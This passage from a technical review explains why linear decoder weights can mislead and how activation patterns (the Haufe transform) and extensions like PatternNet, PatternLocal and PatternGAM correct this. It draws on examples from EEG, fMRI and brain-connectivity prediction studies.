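| Coefficient in the formula | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Least-squares weight | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Covariance with y (proportional to the pattern) | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The weights are exactly right, while the pattern gives x3, which is irrelevant, 90% as much credit as the two relevant features. Under Wilming and colleagues' definition, x3 would count as important because it is associated with y.

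The right benchmark depends on how the data arise and what the analyst wants to know. When a brain response spreads to several electrodes, the signal causes the measurements, as in the simulations with planted patterns. When several measured features instead cause the outcome, a researcher may want to know their coefficients. The weights recover these coefficients only if the model includes every relevant feature and each is measured accurately.

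Wilming and colleagues reply that their definition sets only an outer limit on what an explanation may highlight and is not a complete account of what a model uses. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) make a similar allowance in *XAI-TRIS*, a later benchmark with both linear and nonlinear tasks. They consider a model that uses only some of the planted pixels equally correct, and they designed their measures to penalise false positives more than omissions. Wilming and colleagues also suggest, as a compromise, keeping only the features that both an association test and a conventional explanation method identify.

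In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that the circularity lies in the methods that do badly on benchmarks. They write that the inventors of LIME never specified which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. When a benchmark states its definition, people can at least disagree with it. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove such a definition right, and recommend that experts from different fields agree on it with the people who will use the explanations. They also say that benchmarks provide only partial validation, because no simulation covers every real situation, though a single counterexample can refute a claim about a method.

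This reply is convincing but limited in scope. The simulations measure how badly weights can mislead about where a signal is, which the definition alone does not determine, but they can't establish that patterns are better than weights for every purpose.

In the later paper *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe accept that single-feature importance is not enough, for the reason the two-coin example showed, and derive the correct answer from a causal diagram instead. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten at breakfast + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against the disease. Their modified version gives breakfast no importance, because it is based on what would happen if someone set the glucose level by intervention. Like the pattern in the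 earlier tests, it does well at the task it was designed for. It also requires the analyst to know the causal diagram.

Raskutti and colleagues compared their definitions of importance on ten simulated datasets, some designed so that the definitions would give different results. Each dataset had six specially constructed features and twelve unrelated ones. For nearly all the methods, they calculated importance from the true formula instead of a fitted model, so that fitting errors would not affect the comparison. They also stated which sense of importance each method targets. The lasso, for instance, aims to find the features that belong in a linear model, and its guarantee holds only if the correct model is linear and sparse.

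## Interpreting decoders of brain recordings

Researchers don't know the true signal in a real brain recording, so they have to judge a weight map or a pattern by indirect evidence, such as whether the map is physically possible and whether it reappears in other people.

### EEG, where the forward model is physical

Each EEG electrode picks up a mixture of activity from different sources in the brain, because the tissue of the head conducts current from every source to the whole scalp. This mixing is linear, meaning that voltages from different sources add up and doubling a source's strength doubles its contribution at every electrode. The forward model therefore describes a physical process, and a pattern is the map of voltages that one source produces on the scalp.

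Physics also provides a way to test a map. A small patch of active cortex behaves much like an electrical dipole, a current source and a current sink close together. A computer model of the head can calculate the scalp voltages that a dipole at any position would produce. If a map shows the activity of one patch of cortex, some dipole should reproduce the map.

Haufe and colleagues ran this test on EEG recorded at rest. They used spatio-spectral decomposition, which needs no labels, to find weighted sums of electrodes with strong rhythms. They kept the five components with the strongest peaks in the alpha band (roughly 8–12 cycles per second) and searched for the dipole that best explained each pattern and, separately, the dipole that best explained each filter. The voltage maps of the best dipoles correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only at 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters.

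The patterns led to two sources near the motor cortex, one in each hemisphere, and three at the back of the brain. Both areas are known to produce alpha-band rhythms. All five filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, even those for the three components from the back. The dipoles fitted to the filters lay at the outermost edge of the brain, and would have ended up in the skull or skin if the search had allowed it. Haufe and colleagues fitted these dipoles only to show that doing so is a mistake, since a filter is not a voltage map and has no source.

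The close fit is good evidence that the patterns are physically plausible, but nobody knows the true sources in this recording. The head blurs all brain activity, so the pattern of a badly separated component would also look smooth, and two neighbouring sources can resemble a single dipole.

### fMRI, where linearity is an assumption

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. It does this inside the brain, voxel by voxel, so there is no spread of current to undo. A linear forward model then assumes that the signal in each voxel is a sum of contributions from several brain and noise processes. Haufe and colleagues point out that standard fMRI analyses already assume this. If two processes interact, so that their joint effect in a voxel is less than the sum of their separate effects, the pattern still gives correct covariances but no longer describes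 how the measurements arose.

In their fMRI example, Haufe and colleagues used recordings from an anaesthetised macaque. An electrode in its brain recorded electrical activity while a scanner recorded the blood response. They fitted two filters, one for the voxels and one for the electrical activity at each frequency and time lag, to make the two outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The voxel filter and its pattern were both strong around the electrode, so someone reading the filter weights would have found the right place. But the filter was noisy, whereas the pattern was smooth, extended along the layers of the cortex and fell off quickly across them. The electrical pattern peaked at a lag of 5 seconds and dipped at about 15, much like the blood response in other studies.

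This example is weaker evidence than the dipole fits, because Haufe and colleagues judged the maps by their resemblance to known physiology and gave no score. It still suggests that filters and patterns can differ in fMRI too, even though the skull doesn't blur the signal.

### Predicting behaviour from brain connectivity

Many recent studies apply the transform to functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions. Dividing the brain into 419 regions gives 419 × 418 / 2 = 87,571 connections, each of which is a feature. Each person is one case, and the target is a measure such as a memory test score. The pattern describes only how each connection varies with the predicted score from person to person, because a test score does not spread to connections the way a voltage spreads to electrodes.

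Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, used the transform to compare 36 measures of cognition, impulsivity-related personality and mental health. Their data came from 1,858 children aged 9 and 10 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a large American project. They used kernel ridge regression to predict the measures from brain connectivity at rest and during three tasks, and always tested the models on children from research sites not used for training.

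The models predicted 31 of the 36 measures better than chance. For those measures, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.32 for cognition, 0.10 for personality and 0.13 for mental health.

To compare the 31 patterns, Chen, Tam and colleagues grouped the connections into blocks by brain network and counted how often the patterns for two measures had the same sign in a block. Measures from the same domain agreed in 74% of blocks for cognition, 67% for mental health and 58% for personality, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Clustering the measures by their patterns alone also produced three groups close to the original domains. The researchers concluded that behaviours within a domain share predictive features that differ between domains, although the patterns for personality and mental health overlapped considerably. The patterns were similar at rest and during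 tasks.

Two models can share features even if the tests they predict involve different brain processes. A pattern depends on a model only through its predictions, so a vocabulary model and a reading model that predict high scores for the same children will have almost identical patterns. A correlation of 0.10 between predicted and actual personality scores means the predictions explain about 1% of the variance, so the pattern describes very little of how children differ in personality.

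### Computing and reporting the pattern

Researchers also have to decide which people to compute the pattern on and whether to report covariances or correlations. In two papers from 2026, researchers made opposite choices.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses connectivity to predict whether American participants identify as African American or white. The researchers divided the participants into five folds and trained on four at a time. They computed the covariance between each connection and the predictions across the training participants, then averaged the results over 40 random divisions.

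A model may fit its training cases better than new ones. In the extreme case of unpenalised least squares with more connections than people, the training pattern equals the connections' covariance with the true labels, even if the model can't predict the labels of new people. A clear map from training folds is therefore no evidence that the model works. The researchers tested the model separately on held-out adults and found an accuracy of 85%.

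Averaging over the 40 divisions removes the influence of any one of them, but all 40 use the same people, so their agreement exaggerates how well the map would replicate in a new sample. As a better check, the researchers repeated the analysis on a second dataset of participants aged 6 to 21, and the two maps of regional averages had a correlation of 0.73.

Buianova and Pat (2026), in *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition*, used held-out predictions instead. They predicted general cognitive ability from 317 body measures, such as blood pressure and lung function, in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They pooled the predictions from five test folds and correlated them with each body measure. Predicted ability correlated at −0.44 with fat in the thigh muscles and at 0.40 with the volume of air a person can breathe out forcefully. They applied a Bonferroni correction,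 which makes the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests.

Held-out predictions avoid the first problem, but pooling them mixes the outputs of five different models. If one model's predictions are slightly higher than the others', the difference adds noise to the correlations. Correlations suit measures with different units, but they hide how much each measure changes.

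The significance test carries a greater risk, because readers can easily forget that it tests whether a body measure is related to the prediction, not to cognition. With 25,000 people and 317 tests, a correlation of only about 0.024 passes the corrected threshold. If someone trained the same models on randomly shuffled cognitive scores, the predictions would be useless, but they would still be calculated from the body measures, so many measures could correlate "significantly" with them in held-out people. Buianova and Pat avoid this misreading by calling their analysis descriptive rather than formal inference. An analyst who wants a formal test can refit the model many times on shuffled scores and see how often a correlation as large as the observed one appears.

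### Do weights and patterns replicate?

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, measured how much a map changes when the people change. They drew 400 unrelated adults from the Human Connectome Project, split them into halves of 200, trained a separate model on each half and compared the two maps. They repeated this 100 times. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, which here is essentially the ordinary correlation between the two maps across 70,500 connections. The table gives the range of averages over three cognitive measures:

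| Model | Reliability of weights | Reliability of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.39 |

The transform helped on average but made the results more variable. For ridge regression, the standard deviation across the 100 splits rose from 0.04 to about 0.2, so some pairs of patterns agreed well and others hardly at all. For predicting a person's sex, which is much easier, the transform raised the reliability of ridge regression from 0.34 to 0.53 but lowered that of kernel ridge from 0.48 to 0.44. Doubling the sample to 800 helped only slightly.

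Tian and Zalesky also showed why weights had looked more reliable in many earlier studies. Researchers often compare weights between cross-validation folds, but any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their people, so the weights will be similar even if they would not replicate in a separate sample.

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used 5,260 ABCD children and the same 36 behavioural measures as the earlier ABCD study. They grouped the research sites into ten clusters and compared the halves for all 126 ways of dividing the clusters five against five. With about 2,630 children in each half, kernel ridge regression gave these average reliabilities:

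| Map | Cognition | Personality | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Single-connection statistics | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Weights | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Patterns from samples of 200 children were more reliable than weights from samples of 2,630. The patterns also agreed well between different types of model, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. The two studies differ on single-connection statistics. Tian and Zalesky had found these to be the most reliable measure, though with a reliability still below 0.4.

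How can a model predict fairly well with weights that don't replicate? Chen, Ooi and colleagues derive the answer from a formula. If Δw is the error in the weights, the expected squared prediction error is

Var(noise) + average of ΔwᵀCov(x)Δw.

An error in the weights therefore affects the predictions only to the extent that the data vary in the direction of the error. Suppose two connections each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 adds only 0.1 to the squared error, because the difference between the connections hardly varies. Raising both by 1 adds 3.9. The data barely constrain how the model divides the weight between the two connections, so the division can change from sample to sample.

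Tian and Zalesky had found that dividing the brain into more regions improved predictions but made the weights less reliable, which suggested a trade-off between accuracy and reliability. Chen, Ooi and colleagues found no general trade-off. Across the 36 behavioural measures, those that the model predicted better also had more reliable patterns (correlation 0.78). Noise in the measures could explain part of this. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* (2024) reports that measures with more consistent scores on repeated testing were easier to predict (correlations of 0.62 across 36 measures in one dataset and 0.65 across 17 in another).

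Across model types, however, accuracy was a poor guide to how reliable the patterns were. Linear ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression (0.25 against 0.16), but its patterns were less reliable (0.68 against 0.75).

### Is a more stable map more correct?

A map can be perfectly stable and wrong. An analyst who drew the same picture whatever the data would have a reliability of 1. Chen, Ooi and colleagues make the point exact. Write g for the true importance of the features, f for the map from one sample and f̄ for the average map over all possible samples. Then

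average of ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖².

Split-half studies estimate only the last term, which measures instability. The term before it is bias, the error that remains however many samples one averages. Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct map.

The penalty in ridge regression is one possible source of stable bias. Without a penalty, a least-squares pattern is proportional to the single-feature covariances, so it could not be much more reliable than single-connection statistics. Much of the advantage in the table above therefore probably comes from the penalty, which tilts the pattern towards the directions in which connectivity varies most. Those directions are similar in any large sample, whether or not they are related to behaviour. The penalty removes noise and improves the map if the behavioural signal lies mostly along them. Otherwise it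 makes the map more stable but less correct, and a split-half test can't distinguish the two cases.

The same tilt may explain why the transform increased the spread in Tian and Zalesky's results. If two maps lay entirely along one direction, their correlation would be either 1 or −1. Correlations move closer to these extremes as the maps concentrate on fewer directions.

Researchers sometimes treat stability as stronger evidence than it is. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* (2025) adds artificial brain data to the training set and finds that its generator gives more stable weights than an older one. The paper repeats the warning that stability is not sufficient, but it measured stability across repeated cross-validation folds, which share people, and artificial cases add no information about new people. *Multilayer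 meta-matching* uses patterns from models trained on full datasets as a "pseudo ground truth" for judging models pretrained on other datasets. That comparison can reveal a bias from pretraining, but not one that the full datasets share.

### Head motion and other confounds

Large datasets can share a bias from head motion, because movement in the scanner changes measured connectivity. Chen, Tam and colleagues explain the transform with the earlier example of two connections, but with motion as the noise. One connection equals the score minus motion, and the other equals motion alone. The pattern correctly assigns zero to the motion connection.

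This works only if motion is unrelated to the score. Suppose restless children score lower, so that motion and score have a correlation of −0.3, and both have variance 1. The sum of the two connections still equals the score, but the pattern is now (1.3, −0.3). The connection that contains only motion has a negative entry, and the other connection's entry has grown from 1 to 1.3. The transform can remove only noise that is unrelated to the target. A new sample with the same relation between restlessness and scores would reproduce the error.

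Researchers therefore try to remove confounds before fitting the model. The resulting pattern can depend on whether they remove them from the scores or from the connections. Tian and Zalesky used regression to subtract the part of each cognitive score that age, sex and motion could predict. In the example, this solves the problem for unpenalised least squares, whose pattern becomes (1, 0). But the connections still contain motion, and a penalised model may not cancel it completely. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the pattern for the corrected score is proportional to (1, −0.37). The 2026 study of ethnicity and race instead removed motion, age, sex, education, income and brain size from the connections. In the example, that would leave nothing in the motion connection for a pattern to show.

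Another option is to compare people who moved similar amounts. In *Convergent and Divergent Brain–Cognition Development*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed scans of 2,949 ABCD children taken two years apart. The children moved less in the later scans, so the researchers repeated a key analysis on children whose motion was similar at both times and reached the same conclusions.

All these corrections can also remove real effects. If poor attention makes children both fidget and score lower, correcting for motion also removes part of the relation between the brain and attention.

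Whether a variable is a confound depends on the question. Buianova and Pat removed motion and scanner effects from their brain data, but age was part of what they wanted to study. In their participants, who were 46 to 83 years old, body and brain measures accounted for 97% of the variance in cognition that age explained. The strong negative correlation for muscle fat may therefore mean mostly that older people have more of it and also score lower. The map is not enough evidence for advice on how to protect cognition.

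A pattern from one point in time also may not describe how people change. Xie and colleagues compared two patterns for a test of mental rotation. One came from predicting children's scores from their connectivity at the first visit, and the other came from predicting the change in score from the change in connectivity. The correlation between the patterns was only 0.22. Children with stronger connections within the visual networks tended to score higher, but children whose visual connections weakened more tended to improve more. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because changes in connectivity were measured less reliably (reliability of 0.24) than connectivity at a single visit (0.56).

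### Alternatives to interpreting a decoder's map

Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise researchers to draw conclusions from how well a decoder predicts new data rather than from its weights. A wrong assumption in the decoder usually lowers its accuracy on independent data, so the researcher is more likely to miss information in the brain responses than to report information that isn't there. However, accurately distinguishing responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog shows only that the two images evoke different responses, which is true even in the retina. To show that a region represents the categories, the researcher must test the decoder on responses to cats and dogs that it was not trained on.

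This advice avoids misreading weights, but the accuracy of a model with 87,571 connections shows only that some combination of them carries information about the target, not which ones. Accuracy also doesn't rule out confounds, because a decoder that detects restlessness may predict test scores in new children too.

Searchlight decoding maps accuracy across the brain by training a separate decoder on each small neighbourhood of voxels and plotting its accuracy at the centre. This narrows down the location, but suppressors can still mislead within a neighbourhood. In the heartbeat example, a searchlight that covers both electrodes decodes the response perfectly, so the map shows perfect accuracy at the second electrode as well. A searchlight that covers only the first electrode explains 20% of the variance. The size of the neighbourhood therefore affects where the signal seems to be and how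 strong it looks. Haufe and colleagues add that searchlights cannot separate correlated brain processes any better than patterns can.

A third alternative is to fit an encoding model, which predicts each voxel from the stimulus. In perception experiments, such a model follows the direction of information flow, so researchers can use it to test theories of how the brain computes its responses. With a single experimental condition, its coefficients give the same map, up to scale, as the pattern of an unpenalised least-squares decoder. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the interpretation problem returns when there are many stimulus features, because each feature's weight again depends on the other features in the model.

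They also describe a "feature fallacy", which is to conclude from a model's accurate predictions that the brain uses the features the researcher chose. If a voxel's response depends on the brightness and contrast of an image, a model that uses their sum and difference can predict it equally well. Encoding models that treat each voxel separately also can't cancel shared noise, as a decoder can, which makes weak effects harder to detect.

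Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, keep the weight map but try to measure how far it can be trusted. They define interpretability as the average cosine similarity between the maps from different samples and the true solution. This equals the product of reproducibility, which is the average similarity of the maps to their mean, and representativeness, which is the similarity of that mean to the true solution. A method with a reproducibility of 0.95 and a representativeness of 0.2 has an interpretability of only 0.19, because its maps are stable but far from the true solution.

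The measure's weakness is that it treats the ideal decoder's weight vector as the true solution. In the heartbeat example that vector is (1, −1), so the misleading weight map gets a perfect score and the pattern (1, 0), which locates the response correctly, gets 0.71. The measure shows how well a researcher has recovered the best filter, not where the signal is. The true solution is also unknown in real data, so Kia and colleagues approximate the measure using the average magnetic response to a stimulus. When they chose the penalty using both this approximation and accuracy, they got more reproducible and physiologically plausible maps in their simulated and real recordings.

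Kia and colleagues accept the theory behind the Haufe transform but object that brain studies are often too small to estimate the covariance matrix well. For a single output, the analyst needs only the covariance of each feature with the output, not the whole matrix. But even simple estimates of this kind are unreliable in small samples. When Tian and Zalesky tested each connection separately for a relation to cognition in groups of 200 people, only 12 to 18% of the groups had any connection that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

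## Applying the correction to nonlinear models

A nonlinear model such as a neural network has no single weight vector to transform. Many explanation methods therefore approximate the model by a linear one near a particular input and report the weights of that approximation. These local weights can be large for a suppressor, just as the weights of a linear model can.

Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three features. Let s1, s2 and d be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let

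x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d.

The label is 1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise, so x3 is a suppressor. A model can remove the disturbance from the other two features and multiply the results:

f(x) = (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) = s1s2.

The label is the sign of f. The gradient of f, which contains the weights of the linear approximation at a point, is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). Where s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, it equals (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 gets twice the weight of either informative feature in absolute value. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, the gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a local linear model) all assigned substantial importance to x3.

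### The covariance of each feature with the output

For a linear model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the output. An analyst can compute this covariance for any model from the features and outputs alone. If the features are jointly Gaussian, this covariance equals Cov(x) times the model's average gradient, which is the Haufe transform of the average local weights, apart from scale.

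FIRM, which gave suppressors zero importance in the linear tests, is closely related. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, developed it from an earlier measure for short stretches of DNA. They first find the model's average output at each value t of a feature,

q(t) = average of f(x) over cases with xj = t,

and then take the standard deviation of q(xj) across the data. For a linear model with Gaussian features, this works out as |Cov(xj, f(x))| divided by the standard deviation of xj. Dividing again by the standard deviation of the output gives the structure coefficient without its sign.

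The two measures differ when the output rises over part of a feature's range and falls over another. If f(x) = x1² and x1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of x1 with the output is zero, but its FIRM score is √2, or about 1.41. However, FIRM requires an estimate of the average output at every value of the feature, which may take a lot of data. When data are scarce, Zien and colleagues suggest using the slope of a fitted straight line instead. That slope is the covariance divided by the feature's variance, so it also misses the U-shaped relation.

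### Exclusive-or

Both measures fail on exclusive-or, the relation in the earlier two-coin example. Let x1 and x2 be the coins, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let the label be 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. A perfect model outputs f = −x1x2. Its covariance with x1 is

Cov(x1, f) = −average of x1²x2 = −average of x2 = 0,

and the same holds for x2. FIRM gives zero too, because the average output is zero whether x1 is 1 or −1. The zeros are correct as measures of association, but the map is blank even though the model predicts perfectly from these two features.

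The zeros also depend on the data being exactly balanced. If each feature equals 1 in 60% of cases, x1 has a correlation of about −0.20 with the output. That correlation arises because x2 is unbalanced, so it is a poor measure of how much x1 matters to the label.

FIRM accepts any function of the inputs as a "feature", so it can detect the interaction if the analyst knows which function to test. For the product x1x2, the average output is −1 when the product is 1, and 1 when the product is −1. The FIRM score is then 1, the full standard deviation of the output. But searching for such products is hard, because an image of 64 × 64 pixels has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels, and an interaction may involve three or more pixels.

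Looking at only some of the cases also helps. The output equals x1 when x2 = −1 and −x1 when x2 = 1. These two relations cancel only when averaged over all cases, so a pattern that uses different local weights for each input can still credit both features.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues applied the pattern inside a network instead of around an input. Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products to get y = wᵀx. Many neurons then apply a ReLU, which passes y on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Apart from the ReLU, a neuron is a linear model, so its weights may reflect the noise it cancels more than the signal it detects.

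The method has three steps:

1. Run training images through the network and record every neuron's inputs and its sum y.
2. Estimate a signal direction for each neuron. The simplest choice is the usual pattern, a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y).
3. Send the output back through the network, layer by layer, as when computing a gradient, but use the signal directions in place of the weights.

This method, PatternNet, produces an image of the signal the network has detected. PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the signal direction, which shows how much each input contributes to the output. In the version of the heartbeat example where x2 = 0.5s + d, the weights are (2, −2) and the pattern is (1, 0.5). PatternNet returns the pattern, and PatternAttribution returns (2, −1). The contributions add up to 1 because the dot product of a filter and its own pattern is always 1.

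The ReLU calls for a refinement in step 2. A neuron's weights have to cancel noise only when y is positive, since the ReLU blocks everything else. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate direction for the positive cases:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / wᵀ(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over cases with positive y and E is the average over all cases.

They tested these directions on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the inputs and measured how well a linear model could still predict y from the remainder. If the signal direction is good, the prediction should be poor. In the higher layers, the neuron's own weights did barely better than random directions, while the learned directions did much better. This is good evidence that weights and patterns differ inside real networks, but weaker evidence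 that the patterns are correct, because a pattern makes the remainder uncorrelated with y by definition, at least on the data used to estimate it.

In a second test, they covered up to 100 small patches of each image, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and recorded how fast the network lost confidence. The explanation based on a₊ caused by far the fastest drop. The explanation based on the ordinary pattern did worse than the one based on weights and beat only a random order. But like other tests that remove highlighted features, this one measures reliance rather than association.

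Later benchmarks with suppressors gave mixed results. Both methods were among the best on the linear 64-channel task described earlier. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues trained models to classify noisy images by the Tetris-like shapes in them. The methods again did well on the linear version of this task but less well on most nonlinear versions, and worst when the shapes could appear anywhere in the image. One likely reason is that each neuron has a fixed signal direction estimated from the whole training set, which may not fit a shape whose position varies between images.

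PatternNet and PatternAttribution can also fail in a purely linear network. Suppose a network computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2 from the two electrodes and outputs h1 − 2h2. The output is x1 − x2 = s, so this is the heartbeat model with an extra layer. The output covaries with h1 but not with h2, so its pattern over these two neurons is (1, 0), and the backward pass continues only through h1. But h1 = s + 2d is mostly heartbeat, and its pattern over the electrodes is (9/17, 8/17), or about (0.53, 0.47). Both methods return this map, which gives almost half of the credit to an electrode without any signal. The error arises because they convert each neuron separately. Converting both neurons together, with the formula for several outputs, would give the correct (1, 0).

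### How PatternLocal works

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, avoids this problem by ignoring the inside of the network. It explains one prediction at a time and works with any model:

1. Simplify the input if necessary. The analyst can keep the raw pixels, group them into patches called superpixels, or compress the image in some other way.
2. Fit a linear surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the network near this input. With LIME, the analyst replaces random parts of the input with a reference value, runs the network on the altered copies, and fits a regression in which closer copies count for more. This gives local weights w.
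3. Simplify the real training cases in the same way, and compute the surrogate's output ỹ for each one.
4. Regress the features on ỹ, giving more influence to training cases that are close to the input.

With a ridge penalty λ, the last step gives

a = Cov_local(x, ỹ) / (Var_local(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance count nearby cases more heavily. This is the Haufe transform with a local weight vector and local covariances. Step 3 needs real cases because LIME alters each part of the input independently, so its artificial copies don't show how the features normally vary together.

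In the three-feature example, Gjølbye and colleagues derive a pattern proportional to (w1, w2, 0). At the point where the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), the pattern is (−1, 1, 0), which is nonzero for both informative features and zero for the suppressor. PatternLocal can therefore work on a version of exclusive-or with suppressors, where every feature has zero covariance with the model's output.

The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, however, and these hold only if the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose training cases lose influence with distance according to a Gaussian curve of width h. At the same point, the suppressor's entry is then 2/(1 + h²) times as large as that of either informative feature:

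| Width of neighbourhood (h) | Suppressor's entry relative to x1 and x2 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently and by equal amounts, so the pattern is just the gradient. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor, but then only the weights are local, and the pattern averages over any differences in how the noise is correlated across the data. The analyst has to choose the width, and no single width is safe for every dataset.

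The penalty matters less. As in the linear case, a lasso penalty removes weak entries, while a ridge penalty only rescales the map, which makes no difference here because Gjølbye and colleagues put every map on a fixed range.

### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues used two sets of artificial images with known answers. The first, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels per task. In the linear task, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. In the exclusive-or task, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. In the third task, the shapes move and rotate. Each task has one version with independent noise in every pixel and one with smoothed noise. Smoothing creates suppressors because background pixels then share noise with the pixels of the shape.

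The second set contained 7,500 slices from brain scans of healthy adults, and each slice had three to five artificial lesions. The networks had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The researchers used superpixels because they had only 2,500 training slices of 16,384 pixels each.

They compared PatternLocal with LIME, the plain gradient and four other gradient-based methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientShap, DeepLift and Guided Backprop. They also included Sobel and Laplace filters, which simply find edges in the image and don't use the network at all. PatternNet and PatternAttribution were not among the baselines. There were two scores, both better when lower:

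- Earth mover's distance is the effort needed to move the importance from where the map puts it to the correct pixels, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.
- Importance mass error is the share of the total importance that falls outside the correct pixels.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the exclusive-or task and on the moving shapes with independent noise. On the moving shapes with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes did worse. In a further test on small exclusive-or images, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if it removes the effect of suppressors.

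The results on the brain scans were much less favourable. The table gives average scores for all superpixels or pixels, and then for only those with an importance above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1:

| Method | Distance, all | Mass error, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Mass error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.97 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
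| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.166 | 0.54 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.90 | 0.158 | 0.55 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.90 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.93 | 0.171 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.93 | 0.167 | 0.80 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.96 | 0.185 | 1.00 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.95 | 0.276 | 1.00 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal had a better earth mover's distance than only one method, LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the restricted comparison is more realistic, because people look mainly at the most important regions. PatternLocal has the lowest distance in that comparison, but its score of 0.102 is no better than the 0.101 that Integrated Gradients achieved on the full maps. All five gradient-based methods still have a lower average mass error than PatternLocal, although their results varied greatly between images. The paper's conclusion that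 PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both datasets is therefore too strong.

The comparison also gave PatternLocal an advantage in tuning. For each task, the researchers used a separate set of images to tune the methods' settings so that the explanations came as close as possible to the correct answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none. Someone who needs an explanation of a real scan has no correct answer to tune against, so they would have to choose the width of the neighbourhood another way.

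Gjølbye and colleagues note that PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near each input, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. They add that it assumes each feature means roughly the same thing in every case. Brain scans in a standard position satisfy this, but a pixel in an ordinary photograph may show a face in one image and a wall in the next. In the conference version, Gjølbye and colleagues also test the method on EEG from people imagining movements, where the electrodes stay in place, and report physiologically plausible maps.

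### Additive models

Additive models are nonlinear but much simpler in structure than neural networks. They replace each term wjxj of a linear model with a curve fj(xj) and add up the curves. People often call these models interpretable because they can plot each curve to see how the prediction changes with the feature. But a curve can cancel noise, just as a weight can. An additive model of the heartbeat data would learn f1(x1) = x1 and f2(x2) = −x2, and the second curve slopes steeply even though x2 is unrelated to the response.

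Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the pattern to such models with a method called PatternGAM. In a talk of the same title, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the formula

aj = Cov(fj(xj), output) / Var(output),

where the output is the sum of the curves. For the second electrode this is −Cov(d, s)/Var(s) = 0. Because the formula uses the curve and not the raw feature, it can also detect a U-shaped relation that an ordinary covariance would miss.

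The size of aj is hard to interpret because the curves can have very different scales. PatternGAM therefore fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the feature's curve as the only predictor, and multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient. This flattens a suppressor's curve and scales an informative feature's curve to reflect what the feature predicts by itself.

Additive models can also include terms for pairs of features, which lets them represent exclusive-or. If the model contains the single term f12 = −x1x2, applying the formula to that term gives the pair a value of 1, even though x1 and x2 would each get zero. The analyst doesn't have to search through products of features because the model has already selected them.

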